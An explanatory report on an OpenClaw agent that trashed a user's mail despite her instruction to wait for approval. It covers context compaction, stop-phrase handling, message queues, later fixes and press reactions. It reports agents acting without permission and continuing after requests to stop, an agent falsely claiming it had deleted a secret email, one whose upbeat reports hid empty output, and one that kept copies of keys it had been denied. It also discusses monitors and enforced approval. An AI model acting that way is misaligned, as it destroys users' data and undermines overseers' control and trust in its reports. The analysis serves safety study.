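Compaction remains the most likely explanation, mainly because the only difference Yue described from the trial was the size of the inbox. Carried-over permission may have contributed. It is harder to rule out that the model did not follow an instruction it still had, because long sessions can make models less reliable even when nothing has been removed.

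### What OpenClaw has changed since

Within days, OpenClaw changed compaction again. On 27 February, alongside a revision of its *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), it automatically turned on OpenAI's compaction, which runs on OpenAI's servers, for sessions that use OpenAI's Responses interface. A later change, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, let users choose which sections of AGENTS.md OpenClaw repeats after compaction. As of December 2026, OpenClaw repeats them only if the user turns this on.

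OpenClaw's current documentation, *Compaction behavior and settings*, describes several protections that the February pages don't mention. If the older history is too long for the summarising model, OpenClaw selects a sample that includes older messages from the user. In safeguard mode, it checks the finished summary and can request a corrected one. If the result is still poor, OpenClaw uses the best version available and warns the user that details may be missing.

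These changes make it less likely that an instruction will be lost unnoticed. But the check covers only the summary's structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers. The documentation doesn't list a separate check for things the user has forbidden, so a well-structured summary that leaves out "wait for approval" might still pass.

### Chat rules, standing instructions and enforced approval

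Instead of typing her rule in the chat, Yue could have made it a standing instruction or required the software to hold each command until she allowed it. These options survive different failures:

| | Rule typed in the chat | Standing instruction | Enforced approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After compaction | Remains if it is in the recent messages or the summary | OpenClaw still includes it | Still applies |
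| After the daily reset | Missing from the new session | OpenClaw loads it again | Still applies |
| If the model disregards it | The command runs | The command runs | The command waits for the user |

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compaction and the location of a rule affect whether agents follow it. Chen gave agents workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to do something the rules forbade. Across seven models and 1,323 test sessions, no agent broke a rule while the full conversation was available, but agents broke the rules in 30% of cases after compaction. In a smaller comparison with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, and not at all when it was in the system prompt.

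OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in the system prompt, so Yue's rule would have had a much better chance of surviving there. Chen's percentages probably don't carry over directly to her case, because the test used deliberately short summaries. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived, compared with 23% at 15 words. The test sessions were also far shorter than a pass through a large inbox.

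Version 2026.2.23 of OpenClaw began keeping one copy of AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md per session and refreshing it only after a reset. If an agent running that version writes a new rule into MEMORY.md during a conversation, as Yue's agent said it had done after the deletions, the rule doesn't enter the system prompt until the next session. Until then, the model may have the rule only in the conversation, where compaction can remove it.

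Software can also protect rules that users type in the chat. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and save any lasting rules in a separate list, which they added back after compaction. The list kept more than 90% of the rules, and the agent's model then chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of test questions. Chen added the rules back unchanged after each compaction, and violations fell to zero in the main test. With either method, the model can still break a rule that has been preserved.

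Enforced approval doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If OpenClaw had required approval for every shell command, the commands that trashed Yue's mail could not have run until she approved them, regardless of what the summary contained. Willison's description of the screenshot includes no approval request, so Yue had probably not set this up, or had exempted the commands. The February release also began to require approval for deliberately obscured commands, but those in the screenshot were in plain text.

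This protection would also have made the agent ask before each search, and a user who approves dozens of harmless searches may approve the next command without reading it. OpenClaw could exempt trusted commands through an allowlist, but if Yue had put the whole gog program on it, the agent could have both searched and trashed emails without asking. One approval could also cover a loop that empties the inbox. Because the job was only supposed to produce suggestions, gog's read-only connection would have been simpler.

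## Why messages from the phone did not stop the agent

In February 2026, a user could stop OpenClaw from a phone only by sending a message that exactly matched "/stop" or one of six single words. All four messages Yue sent during the run were longer, so OpenClaw treated them as ordinary chat. By default, it did not pass ordinary chat to the model until the run ended.

### The stop phrases in February

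*Agents* is a change to OpenClaw's source code that, judging by its number, dates from around mid-February. It includes the whole file that handled stop messages. When a message reached the host, the code removed any labels OpenClaw had wrapped around the text, dropped spaces at either end and ignored capitalization. It then checked whether the entire message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt", so a longer sentence containing the word "stop" did not count.

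If the message matched and came from an authorised sender, OpenClaw looked up the chat's session and aborted its run. It also cleared the session's queue of waiting messages and stopped any sub-agents (other agents that the first one had started). The file's confirmation message reads "Agent was aborted." OpenClaw did all this without the language model, so stopping the run did not depend on the model interpreting the message correctly or complying with it.

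If the message did not match, this code did nothing and OpenClaw passed the message on like any other.

The developers had made the matching strict on purpose. Until late February, one of OpenClaw's automated tests checked that "stop please" did *not* abort a run. Strictness makes sense because an agent that stopped at every "stop" would abandon its work on reading "remind me to stop at the pharmacy". But the February code did not even remove punctuation, so "Stop!" and "Stop." would also have failed to abort a run.

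### Yue's messages compared with the list

Yue's first message was "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing", which no reasonable list of stop phrases would include.

Her next message, "Do not do that", contained none of the six words. "Stop don't do anything" began with one of them but failed because of the three words after it. "Stop" alone would have matched. The last message, "STOP OPENCLAW", failed because it included the program's name, and the capitals made no difference.

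Nobody has reported which version of OpenClaw Yue was running, but this matters less because the developers did not add any of her phrases until version 2026.2.24, which came out after her post. The newest release she could have installed was probably 2026.2.22. The update file for OpenClaw's Mac app (OpenClaw, 2026) dates that release to 01:51 Central European Time on 23 February, or 4:51 PM on 22 February in California. If the exchange took place that evening in California, as seems most likely, the release was a little over an hour old.

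The same six words are in the mid-February code and in the code immediately before the change. An older version might have had a different list, but it is very unlikely that "stop openclaw" was on it and was later removed. Willison's description of the screenshot also doesn't mention an "Agent was aborted" message, which is consistent with four failed matches.

Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. The messages she tried didn't work, but "stop" on its own, sent from the same phone, should have aborted the run. OpenClaw's FAQ already told users to send "stop", "abort", "esc" or "wait" as a message on its own, and the instructions for its browser page listed all six words. A user who hadn't read those pages had no obvious way of knowing that adding a word to "stop" would keep the command from working.

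Even a plain "stop" might not have ended everything the agent had started. OpenClaw can run a shell command in the background while the agent does other work. The February stop code aborted the run and its sub-agents but had no separate step for background commands. Version 2026.2.22 also removed the default time limit on such commands. If the agent had started a background loop that trashed old mail, "stop" would have prevented new commands but might have left the loop running. The published description of the screenshot doesn't show whether the agent used such a loop.

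### Where the messages went instead

Ordinary messages went into a queue. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation in a project derived from it, bears the date 16 January and describes several modes for messages that arrive during a run:

- "Collect", the default, held new messages until the run ended. It then combined them and gave them to the model together.
- "Followup" also made messages wait until after the run.
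- "Steer" gave a message to the model during the run, after the command in progress had finished. It cancelled commands that had not yet started.
- "Interrupt" aborted the run when a new message arrived, then started a new run with that message.

If Yue had left the default setting in place, the model would have received all four messages in one batch, and only after it had finished with the inbox. The queue existed only in the running program's memory, so the waiting messages would normally have been lost when she killed the processes on the Mac mini. The model may therefore never have read them as part of that task.

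According to OpenSkyNet, OpenClaw could show the agent as typing in the chat as soon as a message joined the queue, before the model had received it. A user who saw this would naturally assume that the agent was reading the message and preparing an answer.

In his description of the screenshot, Willison wrote that the agent was "ignoring the user's repeated requests to stop". That fairly describes what Yue experienced, since the program as a whole carried on. But the model itself probably had not received the requests, so it could not have been ignoring them.

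Nobody has reported Yue's queue setting, so it may not have been the default. In steer mode, the model would have received "Do not do that" between commands, and if it continued, it was disobeying a direct order. But it would probably also have answered her question about what it was doing, and the description includes no answer. A long command could have delayed delivery of the question, although the agent posted several further commands during those minutes. The default setting explains the silence more simply. She can't have been using interrupt mode, because her opening question would have aborted the run.

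### Release 2026.2.24

The developers changed the list in version 2026.2.24, which OpenClaw's update file dates to 02:59:30 UTC on 25 February, 47 hours and 34 minutes after Yue's post.

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, an early version of the change, added 14 phrases to the original six words, including "stop openclaw", "stop agent", "stop doing anything", "please stop" and "stop don't do anything". The new code also ignored punctuation at the end of a message and treated curly apostrophes as straight ones. Phone keyboards often insert curly apostrophes, so this matters for anyone typing "don't" on a phone.

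This version still left out "do not do that", and the developers wrote tests to make sure that the phrase would not stop the agent. They reversed that decision before the release. OpenClaw's (2026) notes for the beta version list "do not do that" as a stop phrase under pull request 25103 (a proposed code change), along with new stop words in Spanish, French, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese, German, Portuguese and Russian.

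The release notes do not mention "stop don't do anything" by name. However, the phrase is in the early version of the change, and the automated tests that OpenClaw (2026) had in April require it to match, with either kind of apostrophe. After the release, three of Yue's four messages would therefore have aborted the run:

| Yue's message | Before the change | Early version of the change | Release 2026.2.24 |
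|---|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No match | No match | No match |
| "Do not do that" | No match | No match | Aborts the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |

With this version Yue could have ended the run at 6:01, with her second message.

A stop phrase still had to be the whole message. OpenClaw's April tests check that "please stop" works as a stop phrase and that "please do not do that" doesn't. "Stop deleting my emails", perhaps the most natural thing to write in Yue's position, isn't on the list either. A longer list catches more of what people type in a panic, but it can't include everything they might type.

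### Yue's wording in the new list

The new phrases match Yue's screenshot so closely that coincidence is a poor explanation. Someone might have added "Stop openclaw" anyway, but "Stop don't do anything", without a comma, is an odd phrase to invent for a list of commands. "Do not do that" is odder, because it doesn't say what to stop, and the developers had first decided against including it. All three of her orders were on the list within two days of a widely shared post.

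No developer is known to have confirmed the connection. OpenClaw's *docs(changelog): move stop-signal expansion to changes* gives the purpose of the expansion as making sure that "emergency stop messages are caught more reliably", and does not mention Yue. In the same edit, the developers moved the entry from fixes to changes. They may have seen the longer list of stop signals as an improvement to something that had worked as designed, though the edit doesn't give a reason.

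The release notes credit "steipete" and "vincentkoc". The first is the GitHub name of Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, so he was involved in the change himself. No public reply from him to Yue is known, though he could have answered her in the long discussion on X. The Daily Star's report on her case cites Steinberger's acknowledgement that the tool was not finished, but he said this before her post, so he was not commenting on what happened to her.

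### Changes to stopping and queueing since February

Messages that weren't on the longer list still waited in the queue by default. According to changelogs-info (2026), a website that summarises release notes, version 2026.4.29 (dated 29 April) made steering the default. An ordinary message now normally reaches the model during a run.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a documentation page from November 2026, explains when the model receives a user's message. If the user writes "Stop deleting my emails" while the agent is trashing mail, OpenClaw lets the command in progress finish. If more commands are waiting to run one after another, OpenClaw skips them and tells the model that it did so because of an incoming message. Commands launched together all finish. The model then receives the user's message before it decides what to do next.

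This is much better than waiting until the inbox is empty, but it still works only if the model follows the message. If the command in progress contains a loop, the message may also arrive only after the loop has finished. OpenClaw's browser page now has a "Send now" link that can interrupt some but not all running commands. According to the documentation, an ordinary request to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

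OpenClaw still handles stop phrases separately, without relying on the model. Its help page from September 2026, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists all three of Yue's orders, along with "halt". It no longer lists "wait", which was still in the April tests. The page gives no reason, but users often type "wait" before adding a correction and may not have expected it to abort the run. The page's instructions for ending a background command are to ask the agent to kill the process, so a stop phrase alone may still not end one.

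The developers have also repaired several ways in which a correct stop message could fail or take effect only partly:

- By April, OpenClaw recorded the number and time of a stop message and could skip older messages that arrived after it. Otherwise a delayed message might have set the agent working again.
- The April tests also cover a problem with group topics on Telegram. OpenClaw could fail to find the right session if the capital letters in its name differed from those in the stored copy.
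- OpenClaw's *Command queue*, in a version from October 2026, describes how a general stop order cancels waiting messages before it aborts the active run. If OpenClaw did this in the opposite order, a waiting message could start a new run in the middle of the stop.

The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) of 6 June lists another fix, which lets users cancel "/compact", the command that tells OpenClaw to summarise a session immediately. Before this change, OpenClaw did not register a manual compaction as an active run, so "/stop" had no effect until the summary was finished.

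This fault does not explain Yue's case. She said the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, not a command she had typed, and she didn't send "/stop". The agent was also issuing mail commands while she was trying to stop it, so any compaction that might have removed her instruction had already finished.

Before a job that could destroy something, a cautious user can still send "/queue interrupt" to turn on interrupt mode. Any new message then aborts the run, whatever its wording. Even a harmless question ends the work, but that is a minor drawback when the agent has access to years of mail, because restarting an aborted clean-up is much easier than sorting out a mistaken one. The January documentation already described this mode, though it labelled it "legacy", so Yue could probably have used it.

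### Why killing the processes worked

At the Mac mini, Yue could stop OpenClaw without needing it to interpret a message. Once she had killed the program, the model might still have returned one more answer, but nothing on the Mac would have carried out any commands in it.

Killing OpenClaw alone might not have been enough. A shell command runs as a separate process and can sometimes continue after the program that started it stops, so if the agent had started a loop to trash old mail, the loop could have kept running. Yue wrote that she had killed "all the processes on the host", which would also have ended such a loop if she meant every process connected with the agent. Google's servers would still have completed any request they had already accepted.

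A user who has set up remote login on a Mac can connect to it from a phone and kill the agent's processes without going through OpenClaw's chat. Nobody has reported whether Yue had set this up.

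## Other reports of OpenClaw deleting or archiving mail

Yue is the only named user known to have reported that OpenClaw bulk-deleted or archived mail against instructions between January and April 2026. Most other accounts of deleted mail in the English and Chinese press retell her story. The closest to a second case is an experiment in which an OpenClaw agent wiped its own email set-up, but the mail survived.

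Other users may well have lost mail without the press reporting it. Someone whose agent trashes a few hundred messages might complain on GitHub or a forum, or recover the mail and tell nobody. Reporters also had much more reason to write about a director of alignment than about a hobbyist. But Yue's post was so widely read that it gave anyone with a similar experience an occasion to come forward. If large unwanted deletions had been common, the press would probably have named a few more people.

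### Retellings of Yue's case

Retellings differ enough in their details that a reader could take them for separate events. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune on 23 February that Yue's agents deleted "her entire inbox". Three days later, the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) put the loss at more than 200 important emails. Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also gives a figure of over 200. Yue's agent had written only of "hundreds".

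Huanqiu also interviewed other OpenClaw users, who described different failures. Sun Xuefeng, a technology executive, asked the agent to build a platform modelled on a well-known international forum. Its progress reports sounded fine, but it produced only empty folders. Wang Yubo, who runs a one-person company, lost several hours after forgetting to tell the agent to restart a service once it had changed some code. Neither mentioned losing mail.

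### The OECD entry of 28 February

The OECD runs a public monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI and labels its summaries as AI-generated. Its 28 February entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, attributes the "unintended deletion of user emails and hard drive data" to OpenClaw, but names no victim and gives no figure for how much was deleted. The entry also covers ClawJacked, a security flaw that let malicious websites take control of agents running on people's own computers.

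The entry draws on five Chinese articles: two from TMTPost, one from the financial site East Money and two from the technology site Zhiding. The monitor gives a short explanation of how it classified each article, which shows what each contributed:

| Date | Outlet | Subject | Deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | TMTPost | OpenClaw in robots | None |
| 1 March | TMTPost | Making agents obey rules | Emails |
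| 1 March | East Money | Who pays when an agent deletes mail | Emails and hard-drive data |
| 2 March | Zhiding | Hijacking of agents | None |
| 2 March | Zhiding | The repair of ClawJacked | None |

Only two of the five articles concern deleted mail, and nothing in the monitor's explanations suggests a victim other than Yue. The explanation for TMTPost's 1 March article mentions emails deleted "uncontrollably" and an "emergency intervention", which fits her run to the Mac mini. The monitor repeats that explanation word for word as its reason for classifying the whole entry as an incident. The entry's date doesn't suggest a separate event either, since it matches the earliest article, an interview about robots that reports no actual harm.

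The hard-drive data probably came from an accident with a different product. TMTPost's *Deleting Database and Emails*, published on 26 February, paired Yue's case with that of Qu Jiangfeng, a Chinese developer. On 29 January, Qu was using Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool, to clean up project files. The tool acted on the wrong target because a file path contained a space, and Qu irreversibly lost all the data on the drive. Spaces normally separate items in typed commands, so a program can cut a path short at a space unless the path is in quotation marks.

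The two stories were already circulating together. If East Money also told them together, an automatic summary could easily have attributed both to OpenClaw. No published source confirms that East Money was referring to Qu's drive.

The OECD already had an entry for Yue's case, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), dated 23 February. The 28 February entry therefore most likely counts her case again, along with Qu's accident and an unrelated security flaw. A count based on the monitor's entries would include two deletions of mail, although the evidence supports one.

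### Two vaguer entries from March

OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption Due to Malfunctions* (2026), dated 26 March, mentions "unauthorized deletion of sensitive data" and service outages after software updates, but not email. The OECD monitor's reasons for classifying this as an incident cover the outages and security flaws and don't include the deletion. The report is very weak evidence that OpenClaw deleted any data, and weaker still that it deleted mail.

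A more relevant entry from two days later, OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026), says that agents like OpenClaw had deleted important emails and made unauthorised credit card purchases at companies, and that such incidents had occurred in Taiwan. If that is accurate, there was at least one more case. But the entry does not name a company or user, say how much mail was deleted, or list an article that a reader could check. The phrase "agents like OpenClaw" also does not make clear whether OpenClaw itself deleted the mail.

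This entry may be partly about Yue too. Huanqiu's article pairs similar stories in one sentence: thieves charged a user's credit card after the user left OpenClaw exposed to the internet, and Yue watched her emails disappear. A summary of an article like that could turn the theft into a purchase by the agent and omit Yue's name. The entry mentions Taiwan, which counts against this explanation, but does not make clear whether the deletions, the purchases or both happened there.

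### An agent that wiped its own email set-up

The best-documented damage to an email set-up happened on 2 February, three weeks before Yue's post, in an experiment reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Six OpenClaw agents ran on isolated virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents talked to people on Discord, a chat service, and had their own Proton Mail accounts. They could run any shell command and edit their own standing instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

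One of the Kimi agents, Ash, belonged to Chris Wendler. Ash could not complete the registration with Proton Mail, so the researchers helped. Its browser tool then could not log in, but they eventually got the email account working with typed commands. The mail program, Eppie, could send, display and synchronise messages, but it had no command to delete, move or archive them.

Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, asked the agent to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed on Discord that it was keeping a secret, though not what the secret was. Shapira asked it to delete the email she had sent. When she kept pressing, Ash replied at 5:41 PM with several options, including resetting the whole account, ignoring the message, and having Shapira delete the copy in her own sent folder. It recommended the last of these and warned that a reset "would delete ALL emails, not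 just one".

A minute later Shapira typed "resset". Ash looked for other solutions and then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" option. She approved it, and approved it again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then ran the command and wrote, "Email account RESET completed."

The reset had removed only the email set-up on Ash's machine. When Wendler opened the mailbox on Proton's website, the email with the secret was still there. He reinstalled the software by hand, and according to the chat records, Ash was reading and answering mail again by 6 February. Proton's servers were unaffected, although Shapira and colleagues sometimes describe the damage as the loss of a "mail server". There is no sign that any mail was permanently lost.

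This evidence is stronger than that in Yue's case because the researchers published the conversation and the owner then checked the mailbox. His check contradicted the agent's claim that the secret was gone. The false claim began to spread the next day, when Wendler asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day. Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that "Nuclear options work". Another agent put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". An agent's claim to have deleted mail, including the apology Yue received, is therefore poor evidence until someone has checked the mailbox.

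Unlike Yue's agent, Ash asked for confirmation more than once before acting. But it accepted approval from the person making the request without consulting its owner. A rule such as "confirm before acting" would therefore not have prevented the mistake. Enforced approval would have helped only if the software had accepted it from Wendler alone.

The missing delete command made the outcome worse, because Ash would not have needed to reset everything if it had been able to delete one message. Leaving out a delete command makes an agent safer only if the agent can't reach a more destructive one, and Ash had both a reset command and an unrestricted shell.

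Ash's "nuclear" option resembles the "Nuclear option" in Yue's screenshot, but programmers commonly use the phrase for any drastic fix, so the similar wording doesn't suggest that the two failures had the same cause. Yue had told her agent to wait, while Shapira had deliberately pushed Ash towards deletion.

The study also can't show how often OpenClaw agents damage mail, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible and did not try to estimate rates. In everyday use, their agents were more likely to do too little than too much, and readily asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Some of the other email failures were leaks. In one test, Ash gave a researcher who was not its owner a file listing 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher.

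### Unwanted messages without lost mail

The best-known complaint before Yue's was about messages that OpenClaw had sent. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (4 February 2026) describes the experience of Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who started using the agent at the end of January to email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he also gave it access to iMessage, he says it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts.

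Boyd does not describe any deleted mail. But as in Yue's case, the trouble began after he had extended the agent's access beyond a job he had already given it. The damage was harder to undo than in Yue's case because strangers had received unwanted messages, whereas an owner can move trashed email back to the inbox.

A user called Hormold reported a milder problem with a single email. In a post that OpenClaw displays on *Shoutouts*, its page of users' comments, Hormold says the agent misinterpreted a reply and "accidentally started a fight" with the insurer Lemonade. The insurer then reopened the case instead of rejecting it at once, and Hormold thanked the agent.

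### Clean-ups that users wanted

On the same page, drevantonder describes getting OpenClaw to "unsubscribe from a whole bunch of emails" and calls this "Really cool!" Unsubscribing stops future mail but leaves earlier messages in the inbox, so this is not a report of bulk deletion or archiving. Other users praise the agent for finding a PDF in their email or monitoring their accounts, neither of which requires removing mail.

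The set-up for "clearing 10,000 emails" described on OpenClaw's website is the closest match to what Yue's agent did, though that wording is as ambiguous as the project's old slogan. The project also chooses which comments to display, and has little reason to pick one from a user who later found an important message missing.

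## How users, experts and the press reacted

Yue posted her account on a Sunday evening in California. By 3 March a speaker had discussed it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a technology trade fair in Barcelona with more than 100,000 delegates. Nearly all the people who argued about it in that time had no source but her thread. They argued over whether she had been careless, whether a typed request can restrain an agent, how much access an agent should have and who is responsible when one fails.

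### From X to Barcelona

Yue's post went up at 03:25 UTC on 23 February, and Willison (2026) quoted it at 13:01 in *Quoting Summer Yue*. He linked to a second post in her thread, whose ID number dates it to just before 07:34. That is probably the reply in which she blamed compaction, since his quotation ends with that reply. If so, the screenshots circulated for about four hours without her explanation.

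Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded the same day. According to IBTimes UK, he posted a picture of a person handing a rifle to an ape, with the words "People giving OpenClaw root access to their entire life".

The technology press picked up the story between 23 and 25 February, and its headlines differed over whose fault it was. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* said in its full headline that she "allows" an agent to accidentally delete her inbox, and Landymore wrote that she had made a mistake. The Daily Star wrote that OpenClaw "goes rogue", and ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, ran *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*. A programmer commenting on Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) objected to such language, writing that when his own code destroys data, the cause is a bug he wrote and not the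 code going rogue.

By 5 March the post had close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed in Fortune. X counts repeat views by the same person, so fewer people than that saw it. Ahmed notes that Yue had a modest following, so most viewers must have seen the post because other people shared it.

### The charge of carelessness

Yue had already called it a "rookie mistake", but many commenters thought that was too mild. On Slashdot, the user silentbozo asked whether people would give a human assistant their inbox password or set up a copy of the inbox for the assistant to work in. Silentbozo was appealing to least privilege, the computer security rule that a person or program should have only the access a task requires. This is the best argument against Yue, because she had asked only for suggestions, which required the agent to read her mail but not to move it.

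Another user, Tom, replied that most human assistants do have full control of their boss's mailbox. That is a fair point, but a boss can interrupt a human assistant by speaking to them, and Yue couldn't count on being able to interrupt OpenClaw that way.

Her best defence is that she had tested OpenClaw successfully on a toy inbox for weeks. When one Slashdot user advised people to test immature technology in isolation and monitor it closely, another answered, "You mean ... the way she did?" A user called Junta thought such trials were of little use, arguing that language models behave so inconsistently that only a failed test is informative.

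Junta goes too far, because weeks of good behaviour are some evidence of how an agent will behave under the same conditions. But Yue then changed the conditions. A more useful suggestion in the thread was to duplicate the real account and run the agent on the copy. If the size of the inbox caused the failure, a full-size copy would probably have revealed it without putting her mail at risk. Yue did take precautions, but she didn't test the agent on an inbox as large as her real one, and by her own account that difference mattered most.

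Some of the other accusations are weaker. One commenter, test321, blamed her for having no backups, although nobody has reported whether she had any. He also mocked her for giving important instructions from a phone. Another user pointed out that people normally control OpenClaw through chat apps, and that typing the same words at a terminal would have made no difference. She could have killed the program sooner, though, if she had been near the computer.

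JFPuget wrote on X that he didn't understand how people could leave agents unsupervised. But Yue was watching the commands and objecting to them. She had no way to make the agent obey, and watching more closely from the phone wouldn't have changed that.

Much of the mockery was about her job. Gizmodo called it "not exactly reassuring" that someone in her position had made a novice's mistake. On Lemmy, a discussion site where the Tom's Hardware report drew 45 comments, a user called XLE suggested renaming the field "AI Misunderstander". Others reasoned that if this could happen to an expert, ordinary users had even less chance of avoiding it. IBTimes UK reports that many people on X reacted this way, and Ahmed asks what hope there is "for the rest of us".

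Both sides probably read too much into Yue's job title. Alignment research doesn't require knowing which stop phrases a three-month-old program accepts. She wasn't the only AI professional to have trouble with OpenClaw. Landymore mentions a researcher in OpenAI's Codex group who claims to have lost $450,000 when his agent, which had its own cryptocurrency wallet, gave its tokens to a stranger who begged for money.

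### Whether a request can be a safeguard

Some commenters thought Yue's real mistake was relying on instructions to restrain the agent. Josh Devon argued this in a comment on an 8 March article by the security journalist Brian Krebs at Krebs on Security (2026). He wrote that a polite request like "confirm before acting" can't secure an unpredictable system, because an agent may treat the request as a suggestion. He recommended software that checks each command against fixed rules and blocks any that break them.

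Devon had helped to release an OpenClaw extension of that kind and was promoting it, so he had an interest in the conclusion. He also assumes that the agent weighed Yue's instruction and overrode it, whereas she thought compaction had removed it. But his remedy would work in either case.

A Slashdot user called madbrain had reached a similar view from using coding agents. His agents forgot instructions such as never to delete files, so he wanted everything locked by default, with exceptions only for actions he could check and reverse. To stop an agent from publishing code without permission, he moved his access keys to a file it couldn't read. He then found that it had kept copies, so he had to cancel the keys. He also wanted to confine the agent to one part of the computer, but found that this made it useless.

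His rule would have limited the damage in Yue's case more than prevented it. A user following the rule might well have allowed trashing mail, which is reversible for a while, but the rule would still have blocked permanent deletion.

Most of the suggestions Tom's Hardware collected from commenters were for improving the existing set-up. One was to put the rule in MEMORY.md, where it would survive compaction. But a user who adds a rule to such files may not know what else in them contradicts it. Windows Central reports that Yue couldn't say whether she had found every instruction to "be proactive" in hers. Even without a contradiction, the model could fail to follow the rule.

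A larger context window would delay compaction, but a large enough mailbox would still fill it. A larger window also wouldn't help if the model failed to follow an instruction still in its context.

Another proposal was to have a second OpenClaw monitor the first. This could work if the monitor saw only Yue's rule and each new command, because it would need very little context and would be unlikely to lose the rule. A monitor that also read all her mail would have the same problem as the first agent. The monitor would also need the power to block commands, because if it could only send messages, it might have no more success than Yue did. As a language model, it could still misjudge a command or obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

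Tom's Hardware suggests that limiting an agent's "blast radius", the amount of damage it can do, arguably hides the problem. Such limits do leave the agent as unreliable as before, but for an inbox owner they are the most dependable of these proposals, because they work whether the agent forgot the rule, misunderstood it or ignored it.

Commenters also told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. The code did accept that command at the time, and two days after her post the developers changed it to accept all three of her orders too.

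Colin, a reader of Krebs's article, suspected that many OpenClaw users run cheap models, which make more mistakes than one like Claude Opus. Another reader replied that not everyone can afford to use the best models all the time. Either point could be relevant to Yue's case, but the model she used is unknown.

### A product that asks for broad access

Krebs focused more on what OpenClaw could access than on Yue's wording. He allowed his readers "a little schadenfreude" about her, then argued that the program is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. If he is right, users have a strong reason to grant the permissions that make mistakes more damaging, and blaming each of them for it is too simple. Shea-Blymyer had made a similar point to Goldman before Yue's post.

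James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs that far too many people install OpenClaw on their own devices without isolating it. He recommended a virtual machine, a separate network and strict firewall rules. These are sensible precautions against an attacker or a damaged computer, but they wouldn't have saved Yue's mail, which was on Google's servers. An agent in a virtual machine can trash mail just as easily if the owner has connected the account.

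IBTimes UK takes Musk's phrase "root access" literally, as the highest level of control over a computer, and calls it the "technical core" of the matter. But the agent needed only permission to change her Gmail, not control of the whole Mac mini, to empty her inbox.

Krebs also uses Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads material from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads and sends email meets all three conditions. Several people warned Yue about this danger, but nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved in her case. Most of Krebs's article concerns attacks of this kind, and he uses her story mainly to introduce them.

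The usual reply to complaints about access is that an agent can't do much without it. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, had found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet, but he still expected companies to adopt such agents because they are useful and the economics favour them. He sees the open question as whether security can improve quickly enough. Even if he is right about adoption, users can still limit an agent's permissions to those a task requires, which are very few when they only want suggestions.

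### Kate Crawford on accountability

Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California who studies AI, brought up the case at Mobile World Congress. Calix, which sells technology to broadband providers, reports in *Architects of the AI Age keynote with Michael Weening* (2026) that she joined Weening, its chief executive, on the main stage after he had presented a vision of a world powered by AI agents. The company's *Making Sense of Agentic AI Chaos* (2026), a summary of press coverage dated 3 March, presents accountability as a way to build trust and drive growth.

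Crawford said that if Meta's "head of AI safety", as she called Yue, was having problems, everyone should ask how developers test these systems and how people can safely delegate to them. She also argued that technology companies had spent the past decade practising "accountability laundering", which means avoiding responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

She expanded on this in remarks quoted in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill* (Ahmed, 2026). When an agent causes harm, she said, the designer, the company that deploys it, the business customer and the end user can each blame someone else. She called this a "shell game" and expected regulators to demand a clear chain of accountability. She also wanted "accountability forensics", systems that trace where a decision was made.

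Yue's case shows how hard it is to divide responsibility, though it is a poor example of accountability laundering because she publicly took the blame herself. The AI Incident Database lists Steinberger among the system's developers, and Yue as both the person who deployed it and one of those it harmed. It doesn't name the company behind the language model. Yue's admission of a "rookie mistake" covers her choice of permissions and inbox, but OpenClaw's developers decided which messages would stop a run, and the model produced the commands.

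The case also suggests that investigating such an incident would be fairly easy technically, because OpenClaw's session file should show what the agent did. But people who run an agent privately own its session file, and Yue had no obligation to publish hers.

### Suspicions of a publicity stunt

A few commenters doubted that the incident was real. Under the Tom's Hardware article, the reader frankieXZ wrote that the screenshots looked as if someone had posted them to create a buzz, and noted that OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, had just hired OpenClaw's creator. On Slashdot, a user called Tom suggested that Yue had made the story up to go viral, and another user called it a "cynically engineered PR stunt".

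OpenAI did hire OpenClaw's developer. Mijares Torres (2026) reported it in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* on 15 February, a week before Yue's post. The hiring gives Meta a conceivable motive for embarrassing OpenClaw, but none of these commenters offered evidence that Meta had done so.
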